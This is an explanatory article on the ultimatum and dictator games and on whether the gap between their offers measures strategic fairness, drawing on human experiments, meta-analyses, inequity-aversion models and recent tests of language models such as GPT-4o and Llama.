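# The gap between ultimatum and dictator offers as a measure of strategic fairness in AI agents

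## What are the two games, and what is the gap between them meant to measure?

The ultimatum game and the dictator game are economics experiments in which one person decides how to split a sum of money with a stranger. In the ultimatum game, the stranger can reject the split, in which case neither person gets anything. In the dictator game, the stranger has to accept it. People on average offer more in the ultimatum game, and experimenters interpret the difference as the part of their fairness that comes from fear of rejection. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, increasingly make decisions and bargain for their users, and in recent years researchers have had them play both games.

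### The rules, and what a selfish player would do

In the ultimatum game, the proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with another player, the responder. She might propose to keep $7 of $10 and give him $3. If he accepts, they each receive the proposed amount; otherwise, both get nothing. The offer is the share that goes to the other player, here 0.3 or 30%. The two usually play once and anonymously, so neither has a reputation to protect. The review of such experiments in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) includes another version, in which both players move at the same time. The responder states the smallest offer he would take, his minimum acceptable offer, and the deal goes through if the proposer's offer is at least that large.

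Economists predict what purely selfish players would do by backward induction, which means reasoning from the last move to the first. The responder moves last. Suppose offers must be in whole dollars and the proposer offers him $1. He gets $1 if he accepts and nothing if he rejects, so he accepts, and he would accept any larger offer for the same reason. The proposer can predict this, so she offers $1 and keeps $9.

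Game theorists call this outcome the subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is the best one available at every point the game could reach. This condition rules out bluffs. If a selfish responder announces that he will refuse anything under $5, a proposer who knows he is selfish will ignore the announcement, because the responder would still accept $1 if offered it.

In the dictator game, the proposer splits the $10, and the other player, now called the recipient, must accept whatever she leaves. A selfish proposer leaves nothing. *Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998) points out that "game" is a bit of a misnomer, since only one person makes a decision.

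Real players depart from both predictions. Ultimatum proposers share slightly more than 40% on average, according to the meta-analyses cited in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026). Responders often refuse small offers.

### The offer gap and the strategic share

An ultimatum offer of 40% is hard to interpret on its own. The proposer may like fair outcomes, or she may be selfish and careful. As Capraro and colleagues note, a selfish proposer has good reason to offer more than the minimum if she thinks the responder would refuse it. Suppose she is splitting $10 and thinks a $2 offer has a 50% chance of acceptance and a $4 offer has a 95% chance. The $2 offer would earn her $4.00 on average (50% of $8) and the $4 offer would earn her $5.70 (95% of $6), so she offers $4, as a generous person might.

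The dictator game serves as the control because the proposer still divides a sum of money, but the other player cannot refuse the offer. In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) compared the two games to find out whether fairness alone could explain why proposers offer so much. If it could, offers should be the same in both games. With real money at stake, the outcomes differed significantly, and doubling the sum did not change that result, so the researchers concluded that fairness alone could not explain the offers.

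Write U for the mean ultimatum offer and D for the mean dictator offer, both as fractions of the sum. Then:

offer gap = U − D

strategic share = (U − D) / U

With U = 0.42 and D = 0.28, which are close to the human averages, the offer gap is 0.14 and the strategic share is 0.14 / 0.42, or one third. Out of $10, the average proposer offers $4.20 if the responder can refuse and $2.80 otherwise. On the usual reading, she would have given $2.80 anyway and adds the other $1.40 because the responder can refuse. This reading assumes that the dictator offer shows what she would offer in the ultimatum game if the responder couldn't refuse, and that assumption needs its own defence.

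The two measures can come apart, as these invented proposers show.

| Proposer | U | D | Offer gap | Strategic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, expects the responder to take $1 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Selfish, expects the responder to refuse low offers | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Partly generous, partly cautious | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Gives half in both games | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
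| Gives more when nobody can refuse | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.25 |

The first proposer's gap is as large as it is only because offers must be in whole dollars. If she could offer a single cent, her gap would fall to 0.001, but her strategic share would still be 1. Someone who gives almost nothing in either game can therefore have a tiny gap, so the offer gap means little unless the two offers are also known.

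### Two accounts of a gap of zero

Strategic fairness means making fair offers because the other player might refuse unfair ones, while intrinsic fairness means making them because one prefers a fair outcome, whether or not the other player can refuse. One person can have both motives. Capraro and colleagues report that proposers in the ultimatum game typically offer more than they believe they need to for acceptance, which led the economist Colin Camerer to call some of this generosity "altruistic rather than strategic".

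A third possibility, unrelated to motives, is threat insensitivity, a failure to change the offer when someone adds, removes or alters the threat of refusal in a way that should matter. One example is following an equal-split rule, the habit of answering "half each" to any question about dividing money, regardless of the payoffs or what the other player can do.

An agent that offers half in both games has an offer gap of zero, which has two possible explanations. The agent may have a stable concern for the other player and prefer equal outcomes. It then understands that the responder can refuse, but has no reason to change its offer because it expects nobody to refuse half. Or it may not have considered the threat of refusal at all, in which case its equal offers are not evidence of such a concern and suggest that it missed the main strategic fact about the ultimatum game. The mean offers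 in the two games cannot distinguish between these explanations. The problem is less pressing with people, since their average gap is well above zero and they evidently do react to the threat.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) collected 100 valid answers per game from OpenAI's GPT-4o for *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, a guide to running such experiments. In the dictator game, GPT-4o gave away $50 out of $100 every time. As a responder in the ultimatum game, it set its minimum acceptable offer at $1 every time. The $1 minimum seems inconsistent with a strong dislike of unequal outcomes, though a player could coherently object to taking too much without objecting to getting too little.

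Researchers interpret such behaviour differently. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, treat a dictator offer above the ultimatum offer as a sign that a model fails to distinguish the two games. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, consider generous answers more generally and leave open whether a model has learned a pattern for social decisions that carries over from one game to another or is responding to cues in one particular setting.

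### How a language model plays

A model plays by answering a written prompt. Zhang and colleagues use two very similar prompts. For the dictator game, they tell Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, that it is a decision maker paired with another player, that it must divide $100, and that it should reply only with the whole number of dollars the other player gets. For the ultimatum game, they call the model a proposer, say that the other player will accept or reject, and add that both receive 0 after a rejection. The offer gap is how much the model's offer changes in response to those few extra words. The prompts differ in slightly more than the rule, because only the ultimatum prompt uses "proposer", a term from the research literature.

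Small changes in wording can greatly change the dictator offer. Llama gave away 46.4% on average with the neutral dictator prompt, but 22.1% when Zhang and colleagues described it as a "selfish" decision maker. This difference of 24 percentage points is larger than the 14-point gap in the worked example.

Writing the games as prompts sometimes changes their rules. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, turned the games into everyday stories and found it very hard to invent convincing reasons why the proposer should lose her share after a refusal, so in their version she keeps it. They used those stories to test models only as responders. A proposer's offers in such a story could not supply U, because she faces no rejection threat.

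A single answer is not enough, because a model's replies contain an element of chance. It writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every candidate token a score z, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws a token:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that the experimenter can usually choose. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks the top-scoring token, and higher temperatures make the other tokens more likely. Suppose "50" and "30" are the only candidates for an offer out of $100, and the score of "50" is higher by 1. At T = 1, the model answers "50" about 73% of the time and its mean offer is 44.6%. At T = 0.5, it answers "50" about 88% of the time and the mean rises to 47.6%. U and D should therefore be measured at the same temperature, since changing it can change the mean offer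 even when the game stays the same. Wang and colleagues recommend using each provider's default. They found no significant effect of temperatures between 0 and 1, but they tested the consistency of choices in budgeting tasks, not offers in the two bargaining games.

Experimenters therefore ask the same question many times and average the answers. Araujo and Uhlig cleared the model's context before each repetition so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. They began with 100 repetitions per condition and settled on 50 because the answers varied so little. Polachek and colleagues used 150. Zhang and colleagues instead took the model's ten most probable next tokens, kept those that were valid amounts, and computed their probability-weighted mean. Teams normally discard unusable replies, such as a refusal to play or two shares that do not add up to the total, and Wang and colleagues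 advise reporting how many there were. A hundred replies from one model are more like a hundred decisions by one person who cannot remember the earlier ones than like single decisions by a hundred people.

The experimenter must also settle whose money it is. Araujo and Uhlig wrote ultimatum prompts in which the model has $10 to divide on its own behalf, and others in which a user has the $10 and asks for advice. For Llama-3.3-70B, a larger Meta model, they estimate an offer of 91.6% when it plays for itself against another AI at that stake, and about 20% when it advises a human in the same position. If U came from an advice prompt and D from an own-behalf prompt, the gap would mostly measure the change of role. Advice is only one kind of delegation. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) examines what people expect of the model in another kind, where it makes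 the division itself on a person's behalf.

In nearly all of this work the model keeps no money. Wang and colleagues observe that experimenters cannot pay a model, so the payoffs exist only as statements in the prompt. With human players that would be a serious weakness, because Forsythe and colleagues could reproduce their ultimatum results when they paid people but not when they didn't. Calling a model's offer "strategic" therefore has to mean that the offer follows the payoffs and powers described in the prompt, rather than that the model fears losing money.

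### Why the source of fairness matters for AI agents

Chan and colleagues expect that language models may mediate or take part in a large fraction of interactions, including high-stakes negotiations, and argue for testing how they handle cooperation problems before deployment. Many of the parties an agent deals with will be able to retaliate, by walking away from a deal or complaining to a regulator, but others will not. If an agent is fair only because the other party could retaliate, it should become less fair when that party can't, and a test that includes only parties able to retaliate would not reveal this.

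Even splits can disappear when responders cannot punish proposers. In a 1995 experiment by Bolton and Zwick, as described by Bolton and colleagues, people with $4 to divide chose between an even split and one that favoured themselves, which ranged from $2.20 against $1.80 to $3.80 against 20 cents. In one version, a refusal left both players with nothing. In the other, a responder who refused the uneven split lost his own share and the proposer kept hers. Over the last five of ten rounds, play matched the prediction for selfish players in 30% of games when refusal could hurt the proposer and in 100% when it could not. Each version had only ten proposers, and removing the threat does not always have so complete an effect. In the $10 dictator game of Forsythe and colleagues, where the recipient had no say, 79% of proposers still gave something away.

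## How large is the gap in people?

On average, people offer 12 to 16 percentage points more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. That range comes from meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, and single studies can fall well outside it. Most of the variation comes from the dictator game, where offers shift with the players, the instructions and the setting. Average ultimatum offers tend to stay near 40% of the sum.

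### The experiment that put the games side by side

Forsythe and colleagues varied both the game and whether the players received real money. In their dictator game, as Bolton and colleagues describe it, proposers sat in one room and recipients in another, and each person played once with an anonymous partner. The instructions described $5 as "provisionally allocated" to each pair, and the proposer proposed how much each person should get. Everyone received a fee for turning up, and players in the paid version also received their earnings from the game. The team ran the paid and unpaid versions in April and again in September to see whether the results would repeat, and later ran a paid game with $10.

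The dictator results did replicate, both with and without pay. But paid and unpaid proposers gave away significantly different amounts, so offers of imaginary money are a poor guide to offers of real money. In the paid $10 game, the most common offer was 30%. One proposer in five gave half, and about as many gave nothing.

Proposers in the experiment offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, so fairness cannot be the whole explanation of ultimatum offers. But most still gave money in the dictator game, where the recipient could not refuse it, so fairness may be a large part of the explanation.

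### Averages across many experiments

Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from standard ultimatum games with real money, reported in 37 papers. The mean offer was 40.4% of the sum being divided, and responders refused 16% of offers on average. Mean offers varied widely between experiments, from 26% in one in Peru to 51% in one in Japan, though these two had only 21 and 11 participants.

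For the dictator game, researchers usually cite a 2011 meta-analysis by Engel. The meta-analysis found that the mean offer was 28.3% and that proposers gave nothing 36% of the time, according to *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019). The mean does not describe a typical player because dictator offers tend to cluster at zero and at half, as Capraro and colleagues note.

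Subtracting Engel's mean from that of Oosterbeek and colleagues gives an offer gap of about 12 points. This is weaker evidence than a comparison within one study, which can use the same payment, instructions and pool of players for both games. The two sets of experiments differ in more than the rejection threat. Oosterbeek and colleagues left out games with imaginary money, while Engel included a much wider range of designs, among them games in which proposers had earned the money they divided. If people keep more of what they have earned, such games lower the dictator average and widen the gap for a reason unrelated to the fear of refusal.

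A later meta-analysis, *Social preferences across different populations*, reduces this problem by applying closely matched selection rules to both games. It covers only games in which two anonymous people divided at least $4 of real money, with at least eight possible offers, and had not played another game first. It excludes games with earned roles or with labels such as "buyer" and "seller". The mean offer was 41.5% across the 96 ultimatum results and 25.3% across the 144 dictator results.

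The same researchers also estimated each mean with a model that allows for publication bias, the tendency of some results to be published more easily than others. The dictator estimate rose by about five points and the ultimatum estimate by only one, which brought the gap back to 12 points.

| Estimate | Ultimatum offer | Dictator offer | Offer gap (points) | Strategic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
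| Oosterbeek and colleagues minus Engel | 40.4% | 28.3% | 12.1 | 0.30 |
| Matched rules, simple averages | 41.5% | 25.3% | 16.2 | 0.39 |
| Matched rules, allowing for publication bias | 42.6% | 30.6% | 12.0 | 0.28 |

Even the matched sets differ. The median ultimatum result dates from 2001 and the median dictator result from 2008, and the ultimatum players divided about twice as much money on average. The number of rounds may matter more. In the main statistical model, repeated play lowered dictator offers by 16 points and ultimatum offers by only three, which would widen the gap by 13 points, about as much as the average gap itself. The size of this effect is very uncertain because only four of the dictator results came from repeated games, but it is consistent with an experiment by Bolton and colleagues in which dictators decided how much to give based on the money available in the whole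 session, not game by game.

### Earned roles and anonymity

Hoffman, McCabe, Shachat and Smith (1994) suspected that Forsythe and colleagues' wording had encouraged giving. If the experimenter has "provisionally allocated" $10 to a pair, both people may seem to have a claim to it. According to Bolton and colleagues, Hoffman's team therefore ran several $10 dictator games that strengthened the proposer's claim or hid her choice.

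In one version, the proposer became a "seller" who set a price that the "buyer" had to pay. A price of $8 gave the seller $8 and the buyer $2. The new wording alone did not significantly change offers. In another version, players earned the role of seller by scoring well on a current events quiz, and they gave less.

In a third version, not even the experimenter could know what a particular person had given. Most proposers received an envelope containing ten $1 bills and ten slips of paper, while a few received only paper. Each proposer privately left ten items in the envelope, in any mixture of bills and paper, pocketed the rest, and dropped the envelope into a common box. Two thirds left no money, and fewer than 6% left half. A simpler version without the paper-only envelopes gave similar results. Hoffman's team concluded that much of the apparent concern for others depends on what other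 people will know.

Both changes seem to affect the ultimatum game too. Matarazzo, Pizzini and Greco (2020), in *Influences of a Luck Game on Offers in Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, review earlier experiments and list a sense of entitlement and greater anonymity among the factors that lower offers in both games. The 1995 experiment by Bolton and Zwick gives some idea of how large the anonymity effect is. In their simplified ultimatum game, hiding the choices from the experimenter raised the share of play that matched the selfish prediction from 30% to 46%. Removing responders' power to punish raised it to 100%, so being watched mattered much less than the threat of refusal.

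The evidence that anonymity lowers dictator offers is mixed. Bolton and colleagues tested for the effect and did not find it. They thought differences in the written instructions explained why results varied across dictator experiments. About half of the dictator results in *Social preferences across different populations* came from experiments that hid choices from the experimenter, and hiding them had no significant effect on offers in the main analysis. The effect of having players earn their money or role is better established, and both meta-analyses that aimed to compare similar games excluded games with either feature.

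A change that lowers both offers widens the gap only if the dictator offer falls more than the ultimatum offer. That seems likely when proposers feel entitled to the money, because proposers in the ultimatum game still have to consider what the responder will accept.

### The gap as a score for one person

When the same person plays both games, researchers can subtract the dictator offer from the ultimatum offer and use the result as a personality or ability score. Scheres and Sanfey (2006), in *Individual differences in decision making*, did this with 67 students at the University of Arizona. Each student first divided $5 in an ultimatum game, then responded to someone else's offer, and finally divided $5 in a dictator game with a different partner. The mean offer was 47% in the ultimatum game and 24% in the dictator game, a gap of 23 percentage points. Students most often offered half in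 the ultimatum game and nothing in the dictator game.

Scheres and Sanfey treated a larger gap as a sign of a larger "strategic component". Students who scored higher on questionnaire measures of how strongly they respond to rewards and how persistently they pursue goals tended to have larger gaps (correlations of 0.38 and 0.36). The researchers suggested that such students first try to make sure they get a reward and then to make it as large as possible.

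A weakness of the difference score is that, in this sample, it mostly reflected how little a student gave when nobody could refuse. Dictator offers varied much more between students than ultimatum offers did, with standard deviations of $1.10 and $0.43, and the two offers correlated at only 0.28. These published figures imply that the difference score correlated at about −0.92 with the dictator offer and about 0.11 with the ultimatum offer. The score therefore contained very little information about how much a student offered when the other player could refuse.

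The order of the games may also have affected the results, since every student played the ultimatum game first. Scheres and Sanfey found no relation between the offer a student received in that game and what she later gave as a dictator-game proposer, but this does not show whether playing the ultimatum game at all changed her giving. Jiao and Zhao (2023), in *Individualism, Collectivism, and Allocation Behavior*, used the same order with 236 Chinese students, who made ten proposals in each game and were paid for randomly chosen rounds. Most ultimatum offers were between 40% and 60%, while dictator offers were concentrated between 0% and 20%. Repetition and order may both have widened this gap.

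Steinbeis and others (2012) studied children between six and 13. *Decision-making in social contexts in youth with ADHD* reports that the gap grew with age because ultimatum offers rose while dictator offers stayed stable. The gap was also related to performance on a test of impulse control in which children must stop a response they have already begun, according to *Fairness Considerations When I Know More than You Do*. The youngest children could already point out an unfair division, but only older ones acted strategically on that knowledge. A small gap in a six-year-old may therefore mean that the child cannot yet act on the threat of rejection, whereas a small gap in one of the Arizona students usually meant the student was generous in the dictator game.

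Sazhin, Wyngaarden and colleagues (2024), in *Trait Reward Sensitivity Modulates Connectivity with the Temporoparietal Junction and Anterior Insula*, called the gap between a person's offers in the two games "strategic behavior". Their 54 participants, mostly young adults, made up to 24 proposals in each game while in a brain scanner. They divided sums of $15 to $25, and each time had only two options, a more generous split and a less generous one. They offered significantly more in the ultimatum game, as expected. But the size of a person's gap was not significantly related to their sensitivity to rewards, their emotional intelligence or how they responded to low offers.

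Sazhin and colleagues found no relation with reward sensitivity, which counts against Scheres and Sanfey's result from Arizona, though not decisively. If the true correlation were as strong as the one Scheres and Sanfey found, a study of 54 people would detect it about four times in five. Both teams used the same questionnaire to measure the trait, but Scheres and Sanfey analysed its parts separately, while Sazhin and colleagues combined it with a second questionnaire into a single score. The students in Arizona could also choose among eleven offers, instead of the two in Sazhin and colleagues' study.

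Because the score is calculated by subtraction, a participant who chose the less generous split every time would score zero, as would one who always chose the more generous split. A score near zero therefore can't show that someone generally proposed more even splits, which is how Sazhin and colleagues interpret it.

### People with little or no gap

Some groups appear to give similar amounts in both games. In *Social preferences across different populations*, the gap depends on how economically developed the players' country is. The researchers measured development in three ways: an index that includes income and poverty, the share of people who have a bank account, and a ranking of how easy it is to do business. They then used a statistical model to predict both offers at the lowest and highest levels of development in their data.

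On the first measure, the predicted offers for the least developed country were 42.5% in the ultimatum game and 36.5% in the dictator game, a gap of six points that was not statistically significant. For the most developed country, the predictions were 38.3% and 20.6%, a gap of almost 18 points. The other two measures gave gaps of about three points for the least developed country and 15 to 17 points for the most developed. Ultimatum offers differed little between these countries. The gap was smaller in poorer countries because people there gave more when the recipient could not reject the offer.

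The researchers conclude that people in less developed countries "tend to be fair". They assume that proposers correctly judge the smallest offer responders will accept, so ultimatum offers reveal the local standard of fairness. Someone who gives at least that much in the dictator game then counts as fair. The high dictator offers are some evidence for this, since these people gave more than a third of a sum of real money to a stranger who could not refuse it.

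The meta-analysis has no independent measure of how much proposers cared about fairness, such as a questionnaire or their behavior in another task. Experiments in poorer countries also took place outside a laboratory more often, which complicates comparisons with richer countries. In one version of the model, laboratory dictator offers were about six points lower than offers elsewhere, while laboratory ultimatum offers were about three points higher. Dictator offers were still lower in more developed countries after the model accounted for setting, so setting does not explain the whole pattern. By contrast, in studies of small-scale societies by Henrich and others, and by Ensminger, people with more exposure to markets made higher offers in both games.

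In a few experiments the gap has been negative. Matarazzo and colleagues cite two papers in which people offered more in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game. The proposed explanation is that people bargain with a responder who has power but feel responsible for a recipient who has none. If so, that would affect what the gap measures.

### What happens when more money is at stake

Larger sums could raise or lower offers. A generous offer costs the proposer more, but so does a refusal, and responders may be less willing to refuse a small share of a large amount. Novakova and Flegr (2013), in *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*, asked 524 biology students in Prague what they would offer in each game and what they would accept. The sums were imaginary and ranged from 20 to 200,000 Czech crowns, or about $1 to $10,000. Most students answered for one amount, and 101 answered for all five.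 The two columns before the minimum acceptable offer are calculated from the published means.

| Sum | Ultimatum offer | Dictator offer | Offer gap (points) | Strategic share | Minimum acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About $1 | 45.8% | 28.3% | 17.5 | 0.38 | 41.9% |
| About $10 | 43.4% | 27.9% | 15.5 | 0.36 | 37.9% |
| About $100 | 40.0% | 24.7% | 15.3 | 0.38 | 34.7% |
| About $1,000 | 38.7% | 23.6% | 15.1 | 0.39 | 33.4% |
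| About $10,000 | 37.2% | 23.3% | 13.9 | 0.37 | 30.1% |

Both offers fell by a small but statistically significant amount as the sum grew. A ten-thousandfold increase lowered the mean ultimatum offer by less than nine points and the mean dictator offer by five. The gap narrowed by three to four points, but the strategic share stayed almost constant because the two offers shrank by similar proportions. The smallest offer that students said they would accept fell faster than either, so proposers at the highest stakes left a wider margin above it.

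With real money, higher stakes may widen the gap slightly, whereas with imaginary sums they narrowed it. Larney and colleagues combined 31 comparisons of lower and higher stakes, with 3,233 participants in total. Higher stakes lowered dictator offers by about 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how much offers differ from person to person) and had almost no effect on ultimatum offers (0.02). However, the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, and most of the sums were modest, with a median high stake of $100 in the ultimatum game and $20 in the dictator game. One experiment in the collection, by Andersen and others (2011), found lower ultimatum offers in rural India when the stakes rose to about $410.

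Few experiments have raised real stakes in both games, and most of those were small. Forsythe and colleagues doubled the sum from $5 to $10 and found no effect in either game. But they had fewer than 70 players per game, and Larney and colleagues calculate that the data are compatible with a change of about half a standard deviation in ultimatum or dictator offers. When Carpenter and others (2005) raised the sum from $10 to $100, offers fell by 0.36 standard deviations in the ultimatum game and 0.33 in the dictator game. With about 40 players in each game, neither fall was statistically significant, and the experiment could not have detected a moderate change in the gap.

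## Does subtracting one offer from the other isolate the strategic part?

Harbaugh, Krause and Liday (2003), in *Bargaining by Children*, write that the two games together separate a proposal into a fairness component and a strategic component. Subtracting the dictator offer from the ultimatum offer does this only if four assumptions hold:

- The proposer has the same preferences in both games.
- The games differ only in the rejection threat.
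- The two motives add up, so removing the fear of refusal leaves the contribution of fairness unchanged.
- The proposer has some idea of which offers the responder would refuse.

Each of these can fail. Some failures make the gap overstate the strategic part, and others make it understate it.

### A model of the two offers

Let x be the offer, as a fraction of the sum, and let v(x) be how much the proposer values a division that gives the other player x. If p(x) is the chance that the responder accepts, and a refusal is worth 0 to her, then:

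dictator game: choose x to maximise v(x)

ultimatum game: choose x to maximise p(x) × v(x)

The model takes two of the assumptions for granted, since the same v appears in both lines and p is the only addition.

For a selfish proposer, v(x) is just the share she keeps, 1 − x. To describe people who care about fairness, economists often use a formula from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. It expresses inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs in either direction. If a player receives m and the other player receives n, the first player's satisfaction is:

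m − a × max(n − m, 0) − b × max(m − n, 0)

The number a is the weight on being behind and b is the weight on being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that b lies between 0 and 1 and is never larger than a, because people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. A proposer who offers up to half is ahead by 1 − 2x, so for her the formula becomes:

v(x) = (1 − x) − b(1 − 2x)

A refusal leaves both players with nothing, which is an equal outcome with no money in it, so its value is 0.

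Each $1 the proposer gives away narrows the difference between the players' payoffs by $2. If b is below 0.5, the narrower difference isn't worth the dollar, so she gives nothing in the dictator game. If b is above 0.5, she keeps giving until the shares are equal.

Suppose three proposers have different values of b but all believe that responders' minimum acceptable offers range evenly from 0 to 0.4. An offer of 0.2 then has a 50% chance of acceptance, and an offer of 0.4 is certain to be accepted. In the ultimatum game, the selfish proposer can expect 0.40 from an offer of 0.2 (50% of 0.8), 0.525 from an offer of 0.3, 0.60 from an offer of 0.4 and 0.50 from an even split, so she offers 0.4. The same calculation for the others gives these results.

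| Proposer | D | U | Offer gap | Strategic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| b = 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| b = 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The proposer with b = 0.4 cares about fairness. She would give up a dollar if the other player gained more than $1.50 from it, which the selfish proposer would never do. But that trade isn't available in either game, so she makes the same offers as the selfish proposer, and her strategic share is 100%. The gap therefore doesn't measure what proportion of a proposer's motives is strategic. It stays at 0.40 as b rises from 0 towards 0.5, then drops to zero.

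The proposer with b = 0.8 has the same expectations about refusal as the others, but they don't change her offer, because nobody would refuse the even split she already prefers. No proposer in this model offers more than half, so the gap can't exceed 0.5 − D. Someone who gives 45% in the dictator game can have a gap of at most five points, however carefully she thinks about refusal. GPT-4o always offered half in the dictator game, so it could show strategy by offering more only if its ultimatum offer exceeded half.

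### Dictator offers between nothing and half

An obvious weakness of the formula is that dictator offers come out at either zero or half. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge this, since many dictators in the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt's remedy is to let the dislike of being ahead grow faster than the difference itself. Squaring the difference is one way to do this:

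v(x) = (1 − x) − c(1 − 2x)²

The best dictator offer is then 1/2 − 1/(8c), provided c is at least 0.25. With c = 0.5, the proposer gives 25% in the dictator game and, with the same expectations as before, offers 40% in the ultimatum game. Her gap of 15 points is close to the human average.

Fear of refusal alone was enough to produce her whole ultimatum offer, since a selfish proposer with the same expectations would also offer 40%. The usual reading instead attributes 25 points of the offer to fairness and 15 to fear. If c rises from 0.25 to 1.25, the dictator offer rises from 0 to 40% and the ultimatum offer stays the same. The gap therefore differs between such proposers only because their dictator offers differ, much as the Arizona students' difference scores mostly reflected their dictator offers.

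### Why the two motives don't add up

Fehr and Schmidt also worked out what a mixed population would do. They assumed that 30% of responders accept any offer, 30% insist on at least a quarter of the money, 30% on at least a third, and 10% on at least four ninths. Proposers know these proportions but not which kind of responder they face. The ultimatum offers below are Fehr and Schmidt's, and the dictator offers follow from their formula.

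| Proposers | Share of population | Dictator offer | Ultimatum offer | Offer gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 30% | 0% | 33.3% | 33.3 |
| b = 0.25 | 30% | 0% | 44.4% | 44.4 |
| b = 0.6 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Average | | 20% | 43.3% | 23.3 |

Proposers who care a little about fairness have the widest gap. Raising an offer from a third to four ninths lifts the chance of acceptance from 90% to 100%. A selfish proposer doesn't make the higher offer, because it lowers her expected payoff from 0.600 to 0.556. A proposer with b = 0.25 loses less satisfaction from each dollar she concedes, because the concession also makes the outcome more equal. The higher offer raises her expected satisfaction slightly, from 0.525 to 0.528, so she makes it. Judging these two proposers by their gaps would therefore mean classing the fairer one as more strategic.

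The separate effects of fairness and the threat of refusal add up to more than the mean offer when both are present. If nobody cared about fairness, the mean ultimatum offer would be 33.3%, all of it due to the threat. If nobody could refuse, the mean offer would be 20%, all of it due to fairness. These add up to 53.3%, but the mean offer with both motives is 43.3%. The sum is too high because either motive alone would produce part of many offers, and that part is counted twice.

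So the strategic part of the average offer is either 23 points, the amount offers would fall if responders could no longer refuse, or 33 points, the amount a population of selfish proposers would offer because responders can refuse. The offer gap measures only the first. The proportions in the table are illustrative, since Fehr and Schmidt chose them to roughly fit typical ultimatum behaviour and did not estimate each person's b from several games.

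### What proposers expect responders to refuse

The gap also depends on what the proposer believes responders will accept. A selfish proposer who thinks minimum acceptable offers are spread evenly from 0 to 0.4 offers 0.4. If she thinks they are spread evenly from 0 to 0.2, she offers 0.2 and her gap halves, although her motive is the same.

People seem to have workable expectations about which offers will be refused, even when they are young. Harbaugh and colleagues had 310 schoolchildren in Oregon, aged about seven to 18, play both games with classmates for tokens they could exchange for toys or cash. The youngest made smaller ultimatum offers than the older pupils, but their classmates also accepted smaller offers, and the youngest proposers earned more than the older ones. Their smaller offers may therefore not mean that they failed to foresee refusals. The youngest also offered much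 less in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game.

Adults can misjudge how often low offers are refused. Inaba, Inoue and colleagues (2018), in *Preference and strategy in proposer’s prosocial giving in the ultimatum game*, asked Japanese students what percentage of the other players would refuse an offer of 20% of the money. The average guess was 45%, but 57% of the players had set a minimum that ruled out such an offer. Proposers who underestimate refusals may offer less than their own interests require, and the gap would then understate how much they care about avoiding refusal.

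### Is generosity the same in both games?

When the same person plays both games, the gap between their offers may reflect the order of play as well as the threat of rejection. Harbaugh and colleagues cite an experiment by Anderson, Rodgers and Rodriguez (2000) in which American students gave less as dictators if they had already played the ultimatum game, but Honduran students did not. For the Americans, part of a gap measured in that order would come from the order itself.

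A deeper difficulty is that the rules may change how generous people feel. Inaba and colleagues looked for such an effect in 121 undergraduates at Hokkaido University, who divided 1,000 yen (about $8.50) in a dictator game and then played three versions of the ultimatum game. The first was the standard version. In the second, a computer lottery chose the offer, so no proposer was to blame for a low one. In the third, which the researchers call ambiguous, proposers chose their own offers but knew that the lottery would replace half of them, and responders couldn't tell which kind they had received. Nobody learned any results until the end.

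| Game | Mean offer | Mean minimum acceptable offer | Expected refusals of a 20% offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 27.1% | – | – |
| Standard ultimatum | 40.3% | 26.4% | 45% |
| Ambiguous ultimatum | 35.5% | 18.2% | 31% |
| Lottery ultimatum | – | 16.3% | 28% |

These averages fit the strategic account well. Responders were more tolerant when a low offer might have been an accident, proposers expected them to be, and proposers offered about five points less. If that expectation was the reason, the proposers who expected the largest fall in refusals should have cut their offers the most, but the correlation between the two changes was 0.01. Inaba and colleagues conclude that people held back their generosity because the game was ambiguous, not because they had calculated how much less they could offer without being refused. In the model's terms, v changed along with p.

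The students also took the cognitive reflection test, three short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer, so people do well if they can override their first impulse. If proposers are impulsively greedy and fear of refusal restrains them, high scorers should offer more in the ultimatum game. If proposers are impulsively generous, high scorers should give less in the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse. High scorers did give less in the dictator game (a correlation of −0.29), and they didn't offer more in the ultimatum game (−0.18).

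Inaba and colleagues report a similar result from brain scans by Yamagishi and others (2016). The gap was wider in people with a thicker dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region that researchers associate with self-control, mostly because these people made lower dictator offers. Their ultimatum offers differed little from other people's. Yamagishi co-wrote both studies, so they are not fully independent.

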